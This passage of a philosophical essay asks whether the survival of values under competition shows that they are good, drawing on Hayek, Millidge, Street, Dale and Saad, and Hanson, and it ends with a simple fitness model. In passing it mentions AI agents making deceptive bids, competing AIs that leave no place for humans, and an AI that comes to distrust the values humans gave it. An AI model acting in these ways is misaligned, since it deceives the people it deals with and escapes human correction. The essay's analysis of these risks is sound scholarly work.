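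Survival is evidence that a value system is good if good value systems survive more often than bad ones, even if surviving isn't what makes them good. Suppose half of all value systems are good, and that 60% of the good ones survive but only 20% of the bad ones do. Three quarters of the survivors would be good. If both kinds survived equally often, survival wouldn't be evidence either way. If 20% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones survived, only a quarter of the survivors would be good, and survival would be evidence that a value system is bad.

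### The case for trusting what lasts

The best-known argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a lifelong critic of central planning. It has three premises:

1. Groups live by different rules, and the rules of successful groups spread.
2. A rule that has lasted has therefore faced more situations than any planner could foresee.
3. Rules that come through so many tests serve the people who live by them.

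If so, we should hesitate to discard an old rule just because nobody can say what it is for. *Darwinian paradigm, cultural evolution and human purposes*, by the economist Viktor Vanberg, quotes Hayek as writing that selection could take account of "more factual circumstances than individuals could perceive". Suppose a company's purchasing agents always wait a day before paying a new supplier. An engineer who sees only the delay removes the rule, and a year later the company loses more money to one fake supplier than the waiting had ever cost.

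In the December 2025 keynote, Millidge reached a similar conclusion by another route. Human values arose from harsh competition, so competition cannot destroy everything people value. Cooperation is a strong competitive strategy because a group that works together beats the same number of individuals fighting one another. Affection helps people form such groups, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone becoming too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as justice, honour and duty. Other kinds of agent would face the same problems, so a society of many competing AIs might arrive at similar values.

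Millidge expects this only under certain conditions, and AI could change all of them.

| Condition | Why it favours cooperative values | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar power** | Weaker agents can band together against a bully | One system may become stronger than all the others combined |
| **Gains from trade** | Both sides do better by dealing than by fighting | Agents with a single fixed goal may have little to trade |
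| **Reputation** | Cheats lose future partners | Better memory and monitoring could strengthen this |
| **Communication** | Agents can make agreements and form alliances | Agents might share thoughts directly, or merge instead of trading |
| **Limited computation** | A simple rule such as "don't steal" is cheaper than working out every case | Agents might calculate each time whether cheating pays |

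The last condition matters because Millidge regards many moral rules as shortcuts. An agent with unlimited computing power wouldn't need them. It might still cooperate almost all the time, but only because it had worked out each time that cheating wouldn't benefit it.

### Cooperation with whom, and for what

These conditions reward good conduct towards those who have something to offer or can retaliate, which may not include humans. One commenter on Millidge's talk gave the example of companies, which keep agreements, protect their reputations and form alliances, although a world containing only companies would be dead. Competing AIs could likewise build a flourishing civilisation with no place for humans, and perhaps with no conscious beings at all. Another commenter observed that humans evolved to cooperate with others of roughly equal power, and that their treatment of other animals is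 not encouraging.

A third objection was that cooperation for advantage isn't friendship. People drop habits that stop being useful, and an AI that is friendly because friendliness is useful could drop its friends as readily. How much this matters depends on what we want. A customer may be satisfied with an AI that is honest only because dishonesty is bad for business, as long as that remains true. Someone who hopes friendship will exist in the distant future has reason to want AIs whose friendliness doesn't depend on advantage.

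Millidge conceded much of this, replying that competition *can* produce goodness but doesn't always, and that AIs could cooperate without including humans. This weaker claim is still significant because it rules out the view that competition must destroy every cooperative value. But it supports only the conclusion that near-equals will tend to treat one another well.

### Which contest, and what it rewards

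Hayek's argument has a gap at the start, because "the successful survive" is empty if "successful" just means "surviving", as Vanberg (1994) points out in *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*. We can predict what sort of player will win a tennis tournament because we know the rules of tennis, but we could predict nothing if we knew only that some kind of tournament was taking place. A claim about which rules will survive has content only if it specifies the conditions under which they compete. Pilgrim and colleagues' two markets illustrate the same point.

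*Cultural evolution, group selection and downward causation* (Vanberg, 2019) argues that even when groups compete, a benefit to the group can explain a rule's spread only if something turns that benefit into an incentive for individual members to follow the rule. Without that incentive, the group stays stuck with a worse outcome, like the hare hunters.

The premise about testing is also weaker than it looks. Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, explains that selection reliably finds the best available option only if it has unlimited time and an unchanging environment. Neither condition is realistic. Species carry leftovers from earlier conditions, such as the human tailbone, and a new trait can itself change which traits are useful. An AI agent's environment consists largely of other AI agents, which developers replace every few months, so a rule that kept agents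 out of trouble in 2025 had not been tested against the agents of 2026.

Rules may also pass these tests without making people better off. Hayek thought that cultural evolution favoured rules that let groups grow in number, but he wasn't sure that these rules had made individuals happier. *The Evolution of the Market* suggests that selection may operate only on rules, not on groups of people. In that case a rule could spread without even helping the groups that follow it to grow, as foot-binding may have done.

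Hayek knew that what survives need not be good. He wrote that cockroaches have also lasted a long time, and that a nation's moral beliefs can destroy it. Whitman collects such remarks to defend him against critics who accused him of thinking that whatever exists is for the best. If lasting rules may be bad, we need a way to tell when to trust them.

Vanberg finds one in Hayek's writing on markets. Hayek favoured competition under laws that prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and, as far as possible, make owners bear the harm their property does as well as enjoy its benefits. He never claimed that every kind of competition is beneficial. He also judged institutions by whether they benefit the people who live under them, a standard that doesn't depend on survival. Vanberg argues that the same conditions should apply to competition between institutions. Governments can set the rules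 without choosing the winner, as a tennis federation does.

Even then, the rules Hayek admired might not survive. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that the morality of free markets is partly maladaptive for the groups that hold it, and that Hayek underestimated the strength of tribal loyalties. A liberal who became convinced of this would have no reason to stop being a liberal. Few people approve of their values because those values survive, and a simple test is whether they would give the values up if convinced that they were maladaptive.

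### From "fit" to "good"

The philosopher David Hume observed that facts about what *is* the case don't alone entail a conclusion about what *ought* to be. "This norm has lasted 1,000 years" doesn't imply "we should keep it" unless we add that norms lasting so long usually help people, and that helping people is a good reason to keep them. Evidence can test the first premise, which is a factual claim, but no amount of evidence about survival could establish the second, which is a value judgment.

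The word "fit" makes it easy to miss the difference between surviving and being good, because in everyday speech it suggests health or suitability. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine, if some social orders that persist are unjust, persistence gives us no basis for recognising which ones.

Survival could still be informative for people who already have a standard of goodness. Similarly, someone who already cares about health can learn a lot from a thermometer, even though a doctor can't derive "fever is bad" from one. The problem is that selection also helped shape people's standard of goodness.

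### Our own standards are products of selection

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) set out this problem in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes towards them, even attitudes held after reflection. Her premise is that natural selection strongly influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Animals that were drawn to danger, or hostile to their own young, left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they should kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them.

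Realists must explain how selection relates to the truths they believe in. If there is no relation, our values are probably mostly wrong. Street compares our position to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. Reflection won't correct the errors in that case, because we can only judge some of our values by others, and selection has distorted them all.

Realists can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive what is truly good, as it favoured giraffes with long necks. Street replies that this is poor science because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they should protect their children had more surviving descendants, and this would have happened whether or not the feeling was correct.

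Suppose competing AIs developed a strong sense of reciprocity, and people examined it and approved. Their approval would be weak evidence that this sense of reciprocity is good, because similar pressures had produced both the AIs' values and the judges'. Two clocks set by the same radio signal will agree even if the signal is wrong. By the same reasoning, our dislike of a winning value system doesn't prove that it is bad. But Street's argument gives us no reason to defer to the winners, because it undermines their values as much as ours.

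### Replies from realists and constructivists

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that we perceive moral truth against the charge that it is poor science, contending that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists don't need the idea. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then selection pushed our beliefs close to the truth by giving us a liking for pleasure, even though it didn't favor beliefs for being true. If not, our values are badly mistaken, and a realist should be willing to say so. Either way, evolution adds nothing to the doubts that realists already faced.

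This is a good reply to the charge that realism is incoherent, but it offers little reassurance about which of the two cases is ours. It also has to start from the values that are in doubt.

Another common reply is that the argument proves too much. The teaching handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) explains that selection also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to *believe* something, and that it seems absurd to say that good evidence depends on our attitudes. Street accepts the parallel and thinks her argument probably does extend to reasons for belief. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd has grounds to suspect a mistake in the original argument.

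Street's own solution is to replace realism with constructivism, the view that a value judgment is true for a person if it would survive reflection in which they test all their judgments against one another. On this view, selection supplied the judgments people start with, and no independent truth exists for those judgments to match. People can still be wrong. A man who thinks it is acceptable to treat outsiders badly is mistaken if he would give up that belief after thinking it through.

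Constructivism fits the standard of endorsement as approval after informed reflection. If truth about value depends on the values an agent starts with, a locust-like AI that still wanted only to expand after perfect reflection would be making no mistake by its own standards, though we could still oppose it by ours. A constructivist can't expect every intelligent mind to come to share human values, and even a realist can expect this only if such minds can perceive moral truth and care about it.

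### What debunking means for choosing AI values

Developers have to choose values for AI before philosophers settle any of this. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider how arguments like Street's should affect that choice. They compare encountering such an argument to learning that someone slipped you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have good reason to hold it.

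Narrower versions of Street's argument may matter more in practice. Philosophers have used them against the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species. Such an argument could lead developers to drop a value they had wanted an AI to follow, or to take seriously a moral view they had dismissed. It could also change whose preferences count. If people's desire to ignore the interests of digital minds turned out to be a bias left over from the kinds of cooperation that were possible for our ancestors, the case for ignoring those interests would be much weaker.

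Hiding these arguments from AI systems is unlikely to work, because a capable system could read about them online or reconstruct them. An AI that never encountered them in training might change its values when it does so after release, and one that learned to accept them all could end up with almost any values. An AI that learned to distrust values with a dubious origin might notice that its own came from humans, who are fallible and sometimes manipulative.

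Dale and Saad therefore recommend building AI that changes its values too little rather than too much. Responding badly to one philosophical argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly won't be enough to make a dangerous AI safe. People can later fix an AI that is too cautious, if it still accepts correction. Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which acts only when a majority or all of them agree. An argument that fooled one member would then be less likely to fool enough members for the parliament to act on it.

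They acknowledge that the parliament suits situations where waiting is safe, unlike highway driving. They also want it to be cheap enough to compete with less careful systems, which may be the harder requirement. A parliament that has to reach agreement will often be slower than a single AI, so firms that dropped the extra members could gain an advantage, just as Lean did by dropping follow-up checks.

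### Whether to let values change

Robin Hanson draws a more relaxed conclusion from the fact that selection made us. He expects competition to keep changing his descendants' values, and he accepts this. Competition has governed life for about four billion years and animals with brains for at least half a billion, and he judges that those animals' lives have been worth living on average. He also asks people who want to preserve present values which ones they mean. Hardly anyone minds if future people have different tastes in clothes. If our descendants communicated mostly by text and lost interest in music but still enjoyed other arts, Hanson wouldn't consider that a terrible loss. He is more afraid of a world government that tries to prevent such changes, because it could decay with no rival to replace it.

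The question about level is a good one, and it suggests that people should care less about keeping particular customs than about a few general things, such as whether anyone is there to enjoy life and whether they treat one another decently. But the historical record gives Hanson weaker support than he claims. Many animals produce large numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth, so it is far from obvious that the average life has been good. The record also covers only evolved creatures, many of which could feel, so it isn't evidence about Bostrom's workforce of unconscious machines. Hanson predicts that our descendants will eventually value reproduction directly and in the abstract. No creature in the record has done that, so we can't learn from it what such a future would be like.

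Another argument for competition comes from critics of the plan to let AI compete on humanity's behalf, who worry that people shielded from competition would get worse at working out what they really want. Modern standards of evidence spread partly because societies that ignored them lost wars or stayed poor. People also adopt beliefs to display their intelligence or loyalty, so without outside pressure beliefs might drift like fashions. In an online debate about the plan, one participant guessed that bad deliberation could waste more than half of the future's potential value. Another guessed about a fifth, saw little evidence that such decline is ever permanent, and thought competition might prevent roughly a quarter of the loss.

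Both figures are guesses, but competition clearly corrects some errors. A country with false beliefs about metallurgy will build worse ships than its rivals. It is much less clear how competition would correct a false belief about what is worth wanting, since an agent can pursue a worthless goal efficiently. Competition may even make people worse at thinking about goals, if the most persuasive message beats the most accurate one.

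There is also a case that people's values improve when pressure eases. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that human moral psychology adjusts to its surroundings. Where outsiders bring disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, people tend to develop a narrow morality that favours their own group. Where life is secure and prosperous, they can extend concern to foreigners, minorities and animals. This inclusive morality depends largely on people feeling secure, so leaders can destroy it by persuading them that outsiders are a threat, even when outsiders pose no threat.

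If Buchanan and Powell are right, some of the values that people endorse most strongly on reflection would be among the first to disappear under harsh competition. Their disappearance would be a result of the competitive conditions, not evidence about their worth. Millidge's claim that freedom from competition mostly leads to aimless drift also looks too strong, although security only makes moral progress possible and doesn't guarantee it.

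### A conditional rule

Millidge's list of conditions and Vanberg's reading of Hayek both suggest that survival is better evidence of goodness when the people affected by a practice can leave, refuse or retaliate, because their welfare then affects whether the practice survives.

A simple model makes this precise. Let $a$ be what a practice gains for those who adopt it and $e$ its effect on everyone else. Let $\lambda$ be the extent to which other people can make their own gains and losses count for the adopters:

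$$\text{fitness} = a + \lambda e, \qquad \text{total benefit} = a + e$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, a practice spreads exactly when it does more good than harm. This is Hayek's ideal of owners who bear all the harm they cause and receive all the benefit. If $\lambda$ is 0, effects on others make no difference to whether the practice spreads. $\lambda$ can also be negative, as in cattle raiding, where a neighbour's losses help the raider by weakening a rival.

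Suppose $a$ and $e$ are unrelated and each follows a bell curve centred on zero, so half of all practices do more good than harm. The table gives the share of beneficial practices among those with positive fitness.

| $\lambda$ | Effects on others typically as large as on adopters | Effects on others typically ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 100% |
| **0.5** | 90% | 97% |
| **0.1** | 78% | 78% |
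| **0** | 75% | 53% |
| **−0.1** | 72% | 28% |

A practice's survival is fairly good evidence that it is good if it mainly affects its adopters, even when nobody else has any influence. If it mainly affects other people and they have no influence, its survival is nearly worthless as evidence, and is a warning sign if adopters gain from those people's losses. AI systems that serve millions of people probably mainly affect people other than their adopters.

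Earlier cases show why the rule must be applied carefully. GPT-4o's users were free to leave, but many liked its flattery. Chinese families could refuse foot-binding only by sacrificing their daughters' marriage prospects. The ability to leave therefore counts for little unless people know what a practice does to them and have a better alternative. Retaliation is the least reliable of the three, because people can also use it to enforce useless certificates or to punish the generous. In a market, $\lambda$ is also larger for customers with more money. Even total benefit only roughly tracks what people would endorse, because a large gain for many can outweigh the ruin of a few.

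Honesty towards trading partners passes the test fairly well. Suppose an AI agent gains 2 from a lie and its partner loses 5. Lying spreads only if $\lambda$ is below 0.4. Where partners can check claims and trade with someone else, $\lambda$ may well be higher. If honesty lasts there, its survival is evidence that it serves people. In the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, the client could not check anything, so the success of deceptive bids doesn't count against honesty.

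Care for the powerless is different, because we would learn nothing about whether it was good if it died out. Suppose that when someone helps, the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4. Helping then spreads only if $\lambda$ is above 0.25. The powerless are people who can't leave, refuse or retaliate, so for them $\lambda$ is close to zero. Others can raise $\lambda$ on their behalf, as voters do when they pass laws against cruelty and customers do when they boycott a company, but the care then lasts only as long as those people have influence. Humans who could no longer offer AI anything would need somebody to raise $\lambda$ for them in the same way.

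The survival of agents that value growth for its own sake is no evidence that their values are good. A contest over who grows fastest favours agents that want only growth, and would favour them equally whether their values were good or bad. The people who would be harmed by that growth, including those not yet born, also can't refuse it. A city that grows because well-informed people keep choosing to move there offers better evidence, since they could have stayed away.
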